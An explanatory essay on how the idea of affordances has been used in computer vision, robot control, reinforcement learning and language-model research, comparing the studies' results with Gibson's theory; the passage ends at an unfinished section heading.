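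Fouhey and colleagues therefore calculated the labels, using the pose search from the 2011 paper that Abhinav Gupta co-wrote. They divided each room in indoor scenes from NYU Depth v2, a dataset recorded with a depth camera, into cubes 10 centimetres wide. The camera doesn't record what is behind objects, so they filled in hidden cubes by assuming that most surfaces have something solid beneath them. Then they tested every position for each pose. Standing required an upward-facing surface with enough space above it for an adult. Sitting required support under the hips and free space in front and above. They also tested lying down, reaching with the hands and reaching with the feet. Where the data were too poor to decide, they marked the place as unknown.

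The first of their two programs grouped small patches of photographs that looked alike and allowed the same action in the same part of the patch, whether or not they came from the same kind of object. For each group, it learned a detector based on the directions of the edges in the patch and stored a small map of where the action was possible. If a detector matched part of a new photograph, the program pasted that group's map there, averaging the maps where several overlapped.

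The second program was a convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used for images. It divided the photograph into a grid of 50 by 50 cells and gave each cell a probability that the action was possible there. Training adjusted the network to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{2500} \left[\, y_i \log f_i(x) + (1 - y_i)\log\left(1 - f_i(x)\right) \right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the label marks cell $i$ as suitable and 0 if not, and $f_i(x)$ is the network's probability. If a person can sit in a cell and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the cell adds about 0.1 to the total. If the network gives it 0.1, the cell adds 2.3. Nothing in the formula refers to chairs or distances.

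### The scores

For comparison, Fouhey and colleagues built mediated programs, which first estimated either what kind of thing each pixel belonged to, using 13 or 40 categories, or which way each surface faced. A second learned stage then predicted affordances from these estimates, taking the surroundings into account.

The table gives average precision, which is 100 for a program that ranks every suitable pixel above every unsuitable one. Only about 3% of the data was sittable, so random guessing would score around 3 for sitting. The last column shows the second stage's scores when it received the true categories or surface directions instead of estimates.

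| Action | Direct: network | Direct: patches | Through 13 categories | Through surface directions | With true categories or directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 88.6 | 83.8 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 91.3–93.1 |
| Sitting | 37.3 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 48.0–56.2 |
| Reaching with feet | 68.4 | 71.7 | 62.1 | 65.8 | 81.3–82.5 |
| Reaching with hands | 50.7 | 56.6 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 60.8–69.4 |
| Lying down | 82.1 | 76.0 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 87.4–90.4 |

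For every action, the best program without access to the truth was a direct one. On reaching with the hands, however, the network scored lower than all the mediated programs, including the one with 40 categories, which scored 53.1. The patch program outscored the mediated programs on every action, but by only one point on reaching with the hands and by less than two on standing and lying down. The network also had a training advantage, since it learned from 100,000 frames of video, while the other programs used the dataset's standard split.

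### A nightstand mistaken for a wall

Fouhey and colleagues investigated why the mediated programs did worse. The second stage was not the cause, because it did far better when given true categories or directions. To test the first stage, they retrained the software that had estimated categories to predict affordances directly. It improved on every action and roughly matched the direct programs. They did the same with the software for surface directions and reached the same conclusion, that the software could predict affordances but did worse when it had to estimate categories or directions first.

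They attributed this to the way errors pass from one stage to the next. If $h$ gives the same output for two photographs, $g$ can't tell them apart. Once the first stage has labelled a nightstand a wall, the second stage receives only "wall" and often can't correct the mistake. The first stage also isn't trained to prioritise avoiding the mistakes that matter most. Its training penalises labelling a nightstand a table as heavily as labelling it a wall, even though a person can do much the same things with a nightstand as with a table.

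The two sets of categories support this account. With true labels, 40 categories gave better results for sitting than 13 (56.2 against 48.0), because they preserve more information. With estimated labels, the 40 categories gave worse results (25.1 against 28.1), because the software made more mistakes when it had to choose among so many.

This is a convincing explanation of those programs but a weaker argument against mediation in general, because the first stage doesn't have to settle on one answer. It could output that a region is probably a nightstand and possibly a wall, and the second stage could use both possibilities. The last column of the table also counts against the direct approach, since using the true categories or directions gave better results than both direct programs on all five actions. The direct approach did better in 2015 partly because software was bad at recognising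 furniture, and that software has improved a great deal since.

Even with the true categories, the second stage scored only 56 for sitting. Knowing what every object in a room is leaves out a lot about where a person can sit, such as which half of the couch has a box on it.

### Was it really direct?

The labels came from measuring each room in 3D and fitting a human template into it, which is a purely mediated approach. Fouhey and colleagues had therefore trained a network to imitate a mediated program's output. A complete and correct 3D model would have scored 100 by definition, so their experiment couldn't have shown that direct perception is better than such a model.

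A follower of Gibson can reply that the teacher's method doesn't matter. A child could learn which steps are climbable from a parent who uses a tape measure, and later see which ones are climbable without measuring. Gibson's theory requires the light to carry the information, and the network's scores show that even a still photograph carries a fair amount. I think this reply is right, although a score of 37 for sitting suggests that either much of the information was missing or the network failed to extract it.

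Fouhey and colleagues also tested their programs on photographs of rooms in which people had marked the affordances by hand. They measured overlap, which is the area shared by the prediction and the label divided by the total area they cover. The patch program scored 0.17 for sitting and 0.46 for lying down. The 2011 program by Gupta and colleagues had scored 0.14 and 0.46, although it had been trained on that set of photographs and the patch program had not. The patch program had learned something that carried over to human judgements, though its score for sitting was low.

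Another test reversed the usual order by using affordances to find geometry. A program given only the estimated affordances at each pixel found horizontal surfaces with an average precision of 80.0, compared with 76.9 for one that used estimated surface directions. This is consistent with Gibson's view that a perceiver does not have to perceive a thing's shape before its possible uses.

The programs often marked tables and counters as places to stand, and stoves and sinks as places to sit. Fouhey and colleagues accepted this because their labels recorded what is physically feasible, not what is "culturally appropriate". These are possible uses, as is sitting on Stark and Bowyer's upturned trash can. Fouhey and colleagues' description of the sitting test doesn't mention the height of the seat, although Gibson had required a seat to be about knee-high. The template was a single adult, so the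 maps were the same for everybody. The programs didn't account for custom, heat or the strength of materials, so a glass table might well have passed their tests.

### From rooms to handles

Other researchers were marking affordances on objects. Desai and Ramanan's *Predicting Functional Regions of Objects* (2013) presented a dataset showing where people sit, grab and look when they use things like chairs, bikes and televisions. *Learning to Label Affordances from Simulated and Real Data* (2017) describes a network that takes a single colour photograph and produces a separate map for each of 15 affordances.

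A common test today is AGD20K, which covers 36 affordances. It contains 20,061 photographs of people using objects and several thousand closer views of objects (*Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 3,755, while *GROW$^2$* (2026) gives 6,060). In the harder version, a program has to find where a use it has already learned applies to a new kind of object. For example, it might learn where people hold a badminton racket and then have to find where they would hold an axe.

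Zhang and Yeh (2026), in *Zero-shot 2D Grounding with Novel Affordance Types*, reversed this. The objects could be familiar, but the use had to be one the program had never trained on, such as cutting. On an overlap score out of 100, the best earlier affordance program scored 10.6 and theirs scored 22.9. They also asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, for the coordinates of a box around the right region, but it couldn't give them reliably.

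Zhang and Yeh, citing Gibson, explain the low scores by saying that "affordance perception is not object recognition" and that vision-language models (models trained on images and text together) learn mainly to recognise objects. Their own program still finds the object first. It uses a detector to find things relevant to "cut", outlines whatever the detector returns, divides the outlined area into patches, and checks which patches best match the word. The program doesn't need the name "knife", but it is mediated by the 2015 definition because a person can read the outline.

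Usually, more than one part of a scene would serve a given task. In *Affordance2Action*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) labelled every such part in everyday scenes, such as the handle of each mug on a table. In their first 5,000 automatically generated scenes, 77% had at least two valid regions. Their program scored 73 for overlap when the query named the part and 55 when it gave only the task, as in "open the microwave oven". The two scores come from different test sets, but the direction of the gap is believable, since naming the part leaves the program less to work out.

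### The spout and the neck

To reuse a skill with a new object, a robot must match points on that object to points on the old one, as well as identify which region matters. Stojanov, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University worked on this problem in *Weakly-Supervised Learning of Dense Functional Correspondences* (2025). They define a function as the effect one object can have on another object or substance, such as pouring or cutting. This is narrower than an affordance, which would also include holding a kettle.

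Suppose someone lines up a bottle with a kettle so that both could pour along the same path. The neck of the bottle then lies where the spout of the kettle was. Two pixels correspond if the points they show are close together in this position. Formally, the aim is to find the matching $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{p} \left\lVert \pi^{-1}(p) - \pi^{-1}(f(p)) \right\rVert$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels of the first object's working part, $f(p)$ is the matching pixel in the other picture, and $\pi^{-1}$ takes a pixel to the point on the aligned object that it shows.

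Labelling thousands of matching pixels by hand is impractical, so Stojanov and colleagues used other models to make the training data. GPT-4 listed 160 object categories for 24 functions and named the part of each object that performs the function. A vision-language model drew boxes around those parts in pictures of 3D models, and the researchers combined the boxes from different views. Their network learned to represent pixels on a spout as more similar to pixels on a bottle's neck than to those on the rest of the bottle, while still distinguishing the spout's tip from its base.

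On photographs of real objects, the network put 52% of points within 23 pixels of the right place, compared with 44% for the best combination of existing models and 17% for chance. The images were 224 pixels wide, so 23 pixels is about a tenth of the width. Only 25% of points came within 10 pixels. The network improved on existing models, but a robot that missed the mouth of a cup by a tenth of the picture's width would probably spill what it was pouring.

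When the network runs, it receives a picture and a function, with no category. Categories were used only in training, where GPT-4 had to identify the object as a kettle before it could name the spout. One comparison suggests why the researchers trained it this way. When they gave the same affordance model the name of a part, 40% of points were near the right place, compared with 31% when they gave it the name of a function.

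Stanford HAI's *Saw, Sword, or Shovel* (2025), which announced the work, says that newer systems "can infer intent". This network doesn't need to, because the user specifies pouring as the task and the method assumes that both objects can pour. The announcement also says that the researchers had tested it only on images. *Affordance Transfer Across Object Instances via Semantically Anchored Functional Map* (Dong and Zhi, 2026) tested a similar idea on real robots. Its method first reconstructs a rough 3D surface from a photograph, so it relies on shape.

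### Straight from pictures to movements

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models. Engineers take a large model trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on recorded demonstrations until it turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The model never has to report what can be grasped or where. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual training doesn't specify where in the scene to act, so the model has to learn this from the demonstrations.

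These models are as direct as a machine can be under Fouhey and colleagues' definition, but they still depend heavily on recognition. They start from a model that has learned the names of a great many things, and they take instructions such as "put the bowl on the stove", which nobody could follow without knowing which thing is the bowl.

The alternative is to make the robot work out an affordance map first. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes an example called VoxPoser, which uses GPT-4 and two image models to produce maps of where to act and what to avoid, and then plans a movement from the maps. More recent designs put the affordances inside the model. *AffordanceVLA* (2026) has it predict which object to use, where to touch it, and how things are arranged in space. *Afford-VLA* (2026) has it predict a mask and use a compact summary of the marked region, along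 with the original image and instruction, to choose its movements, and *AffordVLA* (2026) trains the model's visual features to resemble those of a separate affordance model. (The three names belong to three different systems.)

Liu and colleagues compared explicit and implicit affordances while keeping most of the control system the same. In one version they coloured the predicted region on the camera image. In another they left the image unchanged and used the region to select which visual features the controller received. Another version used UAD, an earlier affordance program. On their task queries, UAD scored 28 for overlap and their own program scored 55.

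| What the controller received | Simulated tasks (% successful) | Real robot arm (successes out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| No affordance | 87.8 | 22 |
| UAD's map, drawn on the image | 74.4 | 16 |
| Their map, drawn on the image | 94.4 | 26 |
| Their map, used to select features | 92.8 | 25 |

A good map helped in both its explicit and implicit forms, and the difference between them is too small to mean much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the differences on the real arm are also small. The clearest result is that a poor map was worse than none, as Fouhey and colleagues' account of irreversible mistakes would predict.

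An and colleagues found that giving a robot a perfect affordance map can lower its success rate. They used a simulator that records every contact, so they could calculate exactly where the gripper would next touch something. When they supplied this information as an extra image, average success fell from 94.0% to 88.3%. They concluded that a robot has to learn to predict the affordance itself, and that supplying the map gives it a shortcut that competes with the instruction.

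That seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose controller did better with a map drawn on its image. But they tested only one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, the one that varies the object, and An and colleagues found that the true map made little difference on that group. It did harm in tasks where the robot had to choose between several goals, and above all in long ones. A map may also be most useful to a robot whose own vision is weak. Without any map, An and colleagues' model succeeded in 98% of the tasks that vary the object, more than Liu and colleagues' controller managed with one.

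Predicting the map did help An and colleagues' model, but only if they connected the parts correctly. They added a small side network that reads the main model's visual features, predicts the next point of contact, and feeds its own features back:

$$v' = v + W r$$

Here $v$ is the main model's description of one area of the image, $r$ is the side network's description of the same area, and $W$ is a set of learned weights. With no side network, the model succeeded in 93.1% of trials. When $W$ started at zero, the model hardly learned to use $r$, and success was 93.6%. When $W$ started at random values, success rose to 96.2%. In an earlier version, the side network's training errors could alter the main model, and success was 85.5% overall and 62% on the tasks that depend most on following the instruction.

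The side network reads the same features as the main model, so it adds no new information. The three-point gain must come from making the information more explicit or from some effect on training. The gain is weak evidence that explicit affordances help in general, because it rests on one simulated benchmark and one training run for each version.

These maps also differ from affordances in Gibson's sense. An and colleagues' label marks the mug until the robot has grasped it, then moves to the plate. Gibson insisted that an affordance stays the same whatever the observer wants, and the mug is just as graspable afterwards. A mark that appears only where the current task needs it is closer to Koffka's demand character. Liu and colleagues add that a given robot may not be able to reach the regions they mark, so their maps leave out the robot's body as well.

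Knowing where to act was not always enough to complete a task. In Liu and colleagues' hardest task, placing a phone, the arm succeeded in two of ten trials both with and without the coloured map. When An and colleagues' robot failed a long task, it had usually chosen the right target but then made a mistake such as putting a pot down on an occupied burner.

Unfamiliar tools are a harder test, because the movement has to change along with the object. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FuncBridge*, trained robots to hit, sweep and hook with a hammer, a T-shaped object, a pickaxe and a mustard bottle, then gave them a scoop, a shoe and a book. They first compared several kinds of guidance for hitting, all prepared in advance. Showing the robot the paths that a few points on the tool and target should follow worked better than showing it a still affordance image, probably because a still image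 shows where to make contact but not how to get there. Their full system, which predicts such paths itself, also did better with the new tools than policies that went straight from images to actions. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes FUNCTO, a related system that copies tool use from a video of a person. Its experiments varied the tool much more than the thing the tool acts on, which is the side of tool use that Osiurak and colleagues thought people have to reason about.

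The task given to Zhou and colleagues' robot specified which point on a shoe should do the hitting and which point it should hit, so the robot didn't have to discover that a shoe can drive a nail. The researchers also set out to test whether a vision-language model could choose the point on the tool instead.

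## What did affordances become in planning and reinforcement learning?

Affordances became a way for a program to narrow its choices and predict how well a choice will turn out. A robot that can find the handle of a mug still has to decide whether to reach for it now, move closer first or leave it alone. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers proposed several formulas for affordances that could help with such decisions.

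The formulas come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers usually describe the task as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The program follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Its value function predicts how much reward it will collect from a state by following that policy:

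$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards at successive steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 for succeeding at the end, and $\gamma$ is 1, the value is the probability of success. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a certain success delayed by 20 steps has a value of 0.82.

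### Fewer moves to consider

A reinforcement-learning program normally treats every action as available everywhere, so in a maze it keeps considering whether to walk into walls. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, proposed leaving such choices out. They started from an "intent", the result an action is supposed to have. An action fits its intent $I_a$ in state $s$ if

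$$d\left(I_a(s),\, P(\cdot \mid s, a)\right) \le \epsilon$$

where $d$ measures how far the actual results differ from the intended ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and $\epsilon$ is the difference the designer will tolerate. The affordances are all the pairs of states and actions that pass this test.

Suppose an agent on a grid succeeds in moving left 80% of the time it tries and otherwise stays where it is. The intended result is to reach the next square every time, so $d$ is 0.2. Moving left is an affordance if $\epsilon$ is 0.3 but not if it is 0.1. The agent can't move left at all when it is against the left wall, so $d$ is 1 there.

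Khetarpal and colleagues kept affordances separate from rewards. In their example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that has an upset stomach or needs to sleep soon. The agent might get a negative reward for drinking the coffee, but the machine would still make it. This agrees with Gibson's view that affordances don't change with the observer's needs.

They timed a standard planning method on grids of increasing size, in which actions failed half the time. Leaving out the unaffordable actions made planning much faster, especially on grids more than 15 squares across. The drawback is that a simplified plan may be worse. They proved that if a program plans as though every action had its intended result, its total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

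$$\frac{2\epsilon\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $R_{\max}$ is 1, no plan can earn more than 10. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the loss is at most 1.8. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the formula gives 18, which is no guarantee at all.

In another experiment, one neural network learned which movements would work in a box divided by a wall, and a second learned to predict where those movements would lead. When the researchers tried a larger movement than any in training, an ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass through the wall. The paired networks avoided this mistake because the first ruled out the movement, so the program never used the second.

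Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that programmers had to supply the intents, such as moving left. They also describe their approach as closer to STRIPS, a 1971 planning system that listed the conditions and goals of actions, than to psychology. They took the word and some of their motivation from Gibson, but a planning researcher could have reached the same definition without him.

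### Predicting a left turn

Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, tried to keep Gibson's claim that people perceive affordances directly. One of their examples is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A gap that affords a safe turn now may lead to a collision half a second later. The car's own movements also matter, since edging forward may encourage an oncoming driver to slow down.

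An ordinary value function predicts only reward, but the driver also cares about safety, comfort and fuel. A general value function can predict the total of any measurable signal:

$$V_c^{\tau}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\, c_1 + \gamma(s_1)\, c_2 + \gamma(s_1)\gamma(s_2)\, c_3 + \dots \mid s \,\right]$$

Here $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the readings of the signal at successive steps, $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the states the agent passes through, and $\tau$ is the policy for one skill, such as turning left. The discount $\gamma$ now depends on the state and falls to zero when the skill ends. Graves and colleagues define an affordance as this prediction together with a description of where the skill can start, what the agent does and when the skill stops.

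If the signal is 1 at the moment of a crash and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ stays at 1 until the turn is over, the formula gives the probability that the turn ends in a crash. If a network predicts 0.30 for turning now and 0.01 for letting one more car pass, waiting is clearly better, even though the network hasn't predicted when or how a crash would happen.

A trained network can make this prediction from a camera image in a single pass, without identifying the other cars or measuring their distances, which makes the prediction direct by the definition Fouhey and colleagues used in 2015. The network also doesn't have to predict the future one step at a time, a method that lets errors build up. A step-by-step model that was right 98% of the time at each step, and never recovered from a mistake, would be right only 36% of the time after 50 steps. However, the usual training method corrects each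 prediction using the next one, so early errors can still spread while the network is learning.

Graves and colleagues admit that their model "falls far short of a full account of direct perception". They accept that the network contains representations, but say these are part of the mechanism underlying perception. On this view, a driver sees a chance to turn without seeing or reasoning about the representations. Marr could have accepted this, since he had complained that Gibson left the mechanism out. *Affordance-R1* (2025), by contrast, uses reinforcement learning to train a model that processes images and text to *reason* about affordances, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce direct perception.

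Much of the evidence for the theory comes from relabelling older work. Working with other colleagues, Günther had already used general value functions to judge laser welds from camera images, and Graves had used them to steer a vehicle on unfamiliar roads. Another group had used them to time the electrical stimulation of a paralysed leg in cats with spinal injuries, and the predictions adapted to a cat's walking within four steps. None of these researchers had connected their predictions with affordances at the time. Graves and colleagues also showed that their formula covers earlier robotics work on traversability, which had already used the word "affordance".

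The formula is so broad that it also covers a prediction of how long a robot will take to stop on carpet, a weakness it shares with St. Amant's definition. But it is closer to Gibson's theory than most definitions are in one respect. Gibson said affordances could be for good or ill, and the formula covers a predicted crash as well as a safe turn.

### A sponge and an apple

By 2022, a language model could write a sensible plan for cleaning up a spill, but the plan might require a vacuum cleaner that a robot didn't have. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with SayCan, a system built at Google and the robot maker Everyday Robots. The robot had one arm, a wheeled base and a list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge".

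At every step, a language model scored how useful each skill would be for carrying out the instruction, and a value function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the current situation. The robot chose the skill with the highest product:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $\ell_\pi$ is the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ is the current state, and $c_\pi$ means that the skill succeeds. Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink, and the robot can see an apple but no sponge. The scores might look like this:

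| Possible step | Usefulness (language model) | Chance of success (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there if it used only the language model's scores, and would choose the apple if it used only the value function's. The product of the two scores is highest for finding a sponge. Once the robot has found one, the program adds that step to the text and scores the skills again. Picking up the sponge might now have the highest score, at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

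Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions. In the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills, human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, and it carried out 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

Without the value functions, 67% of plans in the mock kitchen were correct. On these figures, affordances halved the failures, from 33% to 16%, although Ahn and colleagues wrote that they "nearly double" performance. Another version, in which the language model wrote steps freely and a program matched them to the nearest skills, got 74% of plans right. Value functions helped most with 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% without them, a difference of five instructions.

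The estimates didn't always describe the controller that moved the arm. Controllers trained to imitate demonstrations succeeded more often, but the value functions came from controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The published demonstration software had no value function for its arm, so it used an object detector instead. In that software, "affordance" meant little more than that the program had found the right object, which is the mediated approach.

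SayCan was also limited to its list of skills and had little information about whether a step had worked. Researchers later extended it with feedback from success detectors, scene descriptions and people. Many robots now instead use vision-language-action models, which don't need SayCan's separate scores.

Adding an affordance step to these models can still help. *Afford-VLA* scored 95.4 without an affordance step, 96.5 when a separate program supplied the affordance, and 97.4 when the model learned to predict and use the affordance together. The gain is small partly because the baseline was already high. *A$^2$-VLA* (2026) tackles unfamiliar tools, which SayCan's fixed list couldn't cover. A software agent suggests which part of a new tool to use, tries different contact points and angles in simulation, and gives the result to the robot's policy.

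### What the formulas kept from Gibson

All these definitions keep Gibson's idea that affordances depend on the agent's abilities. If engineers gave a robot a weaker gripper, it would have to learn new probabilities and values. The definitions also keep affordances closely connected to action, since the agent uses its predictions to decide what to do. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* (2026) extends the term to what one agent can achieve through another, such as getting help with a recipe.

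Affordances in these systems are still partly independent of the agent's goals, as they were for Gibson. In SayCan, the instruction affects only the language model's score, so the apple is just as easy to pick up whether someone wants fruit or a sponge. But designers decide which intents, signals and skills to include, usually with some purpose in mind. If nobody lists moving left as an intent, Khetarpal and colleagues' program has no affordance for it, even though Gibson would say that an open space to the left affords the move.

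The main part of Gibson's theory missing from this work is his account of the information in the environment. Khetarpal and colleagues gave their program the agent's position, so it had nothing to perceive. Graves and colleagues' networks and SayCan can work from camera images, but neither paper identifies the visual pattern that specifies success. Warren and Whang did identify such a pattern for doorways. A good prediction shows that the image contains useful information, but not what that information is.

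### A button that looked like a slider

Reinforcement learning may also help explain how people perceive affordances. Liao, Todi and colleagues argued in *Rediscovering Affordance* (2021) that people learn from success and failure which movements to try on the things they see. They distinguished their account from Khetarpal and colleagues' work, which concerned tiny movements at each moment rather than actions such as pressing and grasping.

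In one experiment, 24 people handled two 3D-printed controls, then judged a new round one without touching it. Their ratings of whether they could press it depended on whether the round control they had just used was a button or a dial. In a second experiment, the same people saw a control that looked like a slider but worked only as a button. At first, 22 of them expected it to slide. They could try one action per round, and 23 worked out within four rounds that they had to press it.

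A simulated robot arm that had learned to use buttons and sliders had the same problem. It needed nearly 40 policy updates to succeed 90% of the time, while people needed two to four tries. The real gap is probably larger, because each update normally uses many attempts. Liao and colleagues point out that people have years of experience with similar objects and can learn from very few examples.

Liao and colleagues also asked people how they had judged the round control. On a seven-point scale, the median rating was 7 for recognising something familiar, 7 for imagining a movement, and 4 for comparing the object with their own body. Liao and colleagues treat this comparison as Gibson's explanation, but Gibson didn't think people had to make it. Warren and Whang's two angles give a doorway's width in units of the viewer's eye height without a separate comparison. The lower rating for conscious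 comparison is therefore weak evidence against Gibson, and people may not know how their own vision works.

### Would you cross the plank?

In 2025, Liao and Holz based their theory of internal models on computational rationality, the idea that people make the best decisions they can with limited information, time and mental effort. In such a model, each possible action comes with two estimates:

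$$\langle \text{action},\ \text{confidence},\ \text{predicted utility} \rangle$$

Confidence is the estimated chance of success, and predicted utility is the estimated worth of the result. People can form these estimates by matching what they see to past experience or by imagining the movement. Liao and Holz call the estimates internal affordances and distinguish them from external affordances, the actions that are physically possible whether or not anyone notices them. External affordances are close to what Gibson meant by the word, but Liao and Holz reject his account of how people perceive them.

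They asked eight people, aged 25 to 30, about imagined scenes.

| Imagined scene | First answers | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| An egg in your hand | All 8 said it could break | With thick sponge covering the room and the person, 6 said it could no longer break |
| A $1 lottery ticket with a $100 prize | At odds of 1 in 1,000, nobody would buy it | At 1 in 10, all 8 would |
| A sturdy plank with $100 at the far end | With a safety net, all 8 said they could cross | Above a drop of several hundred feet, 5 said they couldn't, and 3 said they could but wouldn't |
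| Rocks across a stream | With flat rocks close together, all 8 relied on familiar features | With wet, uneven rocks further apart, 7 also imagined the movement |
| A row of stiff doors | After the first opened, all 8 expected the second to open | After the second stuck, 3 expected the third to stay shut, 3 were unsure and 2 expected it to open |

A follower of Gibson could answer that these people weren't looking at an egg or a plank. They had only a verbal description and had to imagine the rest, whereas Gibson's theory is about the information available to someone who can look around. Their answers could have been the same even if people perceive real affordances directly.

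The details of the scenes also allow a Gibsonian reply. Liao and Holz argue that the sponge changes only the internal model, because the egg stays the same. But the sponge also changes the surroundings, since a room lined with it has fewer hard surfaces to break an egg on. The three people who said they could cross the plank but wouldn't were making Gibson's distinction between what a place affords and what someone wants to do. The other five may have meant the same thing by "couldn't", or thought that fear would make them fall. Gibson could also count a possible fatal fall as another affordance, rather than as a low utility attached to crossing.

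In the lottery example, Liao and Holz calculate the better ticket's expected utility as $10 by multiplying the $100 prize by the one-in-ten chance of winning. This is a problem for the theory because the figure already includes the chance of success, which they otherwise treat separately as confidence. SayCan separates utility from the chance of success more cleanly.

Other writers now also include people's wants in the idea of an affordance. In *Affordances Theory*, Pan (2026) says that needs and goals help shape how people perceive and use objects, and lists computational rationality as a related theory. But needs don't have to be part of the affordance to explain how people choose. In *Learning the affordance landscape for visually guided steering*, Fajen (2026) considers people steering through a series of points. Several paths may work, but some are easier to control than others, depending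 on how fast the person can move and turn.

The false slider is harder for Gibson's followers to explain. After people failed to slide it, the control looked the same as before, but on the second try 11 people expected to rotate it and seven expected to press it. Gibson's followers can say that the failed attempt gave people new information through touch, but it is hard to account for those guesses without memory or imagination.

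## Can models trained on text and images work out what things can be used for?

Gibson linked perceiving affordances to having a body that can act. A language model has no body and learns from text, or text and images. If it can work out that a newspaper would keep the wind off someone's face, then either knowing about uses doesn't require a body, or people have written down enough of what they learned through their bodies for the model to learn from it.

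### A newspaper, a matchbook and a ski mask

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, devised a test of this long before large language models existed. They were arguing against the theory that the meaning of a word consists of its relations to other words. The theory had working versions, including Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA). LSA counts how often each word occurs in each of many thousands of texts, then compresses the counts into a few hundred numbers per word. It measures how closely two words are related by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$:

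$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

Words that turn up in similar texts score close to 1, and unrelated words score close to 0.

Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short stories, each with three endings. In one, Mike is freezing in a brisk wind and can't afford a scarf, so he buys something else to cover his face. Twenty-four students rated each ending from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The ratings below come from the students who judged sense before doing a second task.

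| Kind of use | What Mike buys | Cosine with "face" | Average cosine, all stories | Average rating, all stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable | Newspaper | 0.06 | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Unusual and unworkable | Matchbook | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.31 |
| Familiar | Ski mask | 0.46 | 0.25 | 6.10 |

The students easily told the newspaper from the matchbook, but LSA couldn't. This shows that people were using something LSA lacked. It doesn't show how often LSA would fail on ordinary text, because Glenberg and Robertson had chosen the sentences so that LSA would score the two kinds alike. A later experiment used the same objects in sensible and senseless sentences. Someone on her hands and knees can scrape beer stains off a floor tile, for example, but not off a ceiling tile.

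Glenberg and Robertson proposed that a reader connects the words to objects, works out what those objects afford, and checks whether the affordances fit together. For example, drying one's feet with glasses makes no sense until the reader learns that they are a clown's glasses carved from sponge. They took the idea of affordances from Gibson, but said in a footnote that people don't necessarily perceive affordances directly.

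### Shirts, towels and GPT-3

In 2019, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, concluded that the language models of the time still learned only associations that people had explicitly written down. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, then tried Glenberg and Robertson's 18 stories on three models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. They mainly measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability:

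$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 p(\text{word})$$

The lower the probability a model gives a word, the higher the word's surprisal. Suppose a story says Erik dried his wet feet with his shirt, which is an unusual but workable use. If a model gives "shirt" a probability of 1 in 8, the surprisal is 3 bits. If it gives "glasses", which wouldn't work, a probability of 1 in 64, the surprisal is 6 bits. GPT-3's surprisal was reliably higher for unworkable uses than for unusual but workable ones. BERT and RoBERTa showed no such difference.

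Jones and colleagues also collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one ending per story. GPT-3's surprisal accounted for 13% of the variation in the ratings, while whether the use was workable accounted for 34%. The researchers took this as evidence that people draw on more than the statistics of language.

Surprisal is an awkward measure for that conclusion, because a use can be sensible but unexpected, and nobody asked GPT-3 whether the stories made sense. Jones and colleagues also describe a 2012 study in which Brendan Johns and Michael Jones added people's descriptions of how things look and feel to word statistics. Their model then ranked the three kinds of ending in the same order as people do. LSA may therefore have lacked perceptual information, which the model could get second-hand from the reports of people with bodies.

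GPT-3 is now several generations out of date. If the test were repeated on a current model, the results would be hard to interpret, because the stories have been on the web for years and may be in the model's training data. More recent tests use new problems, and most require the model to find a suitable object rather than judge a sentence.

### A coin for a screwdriver

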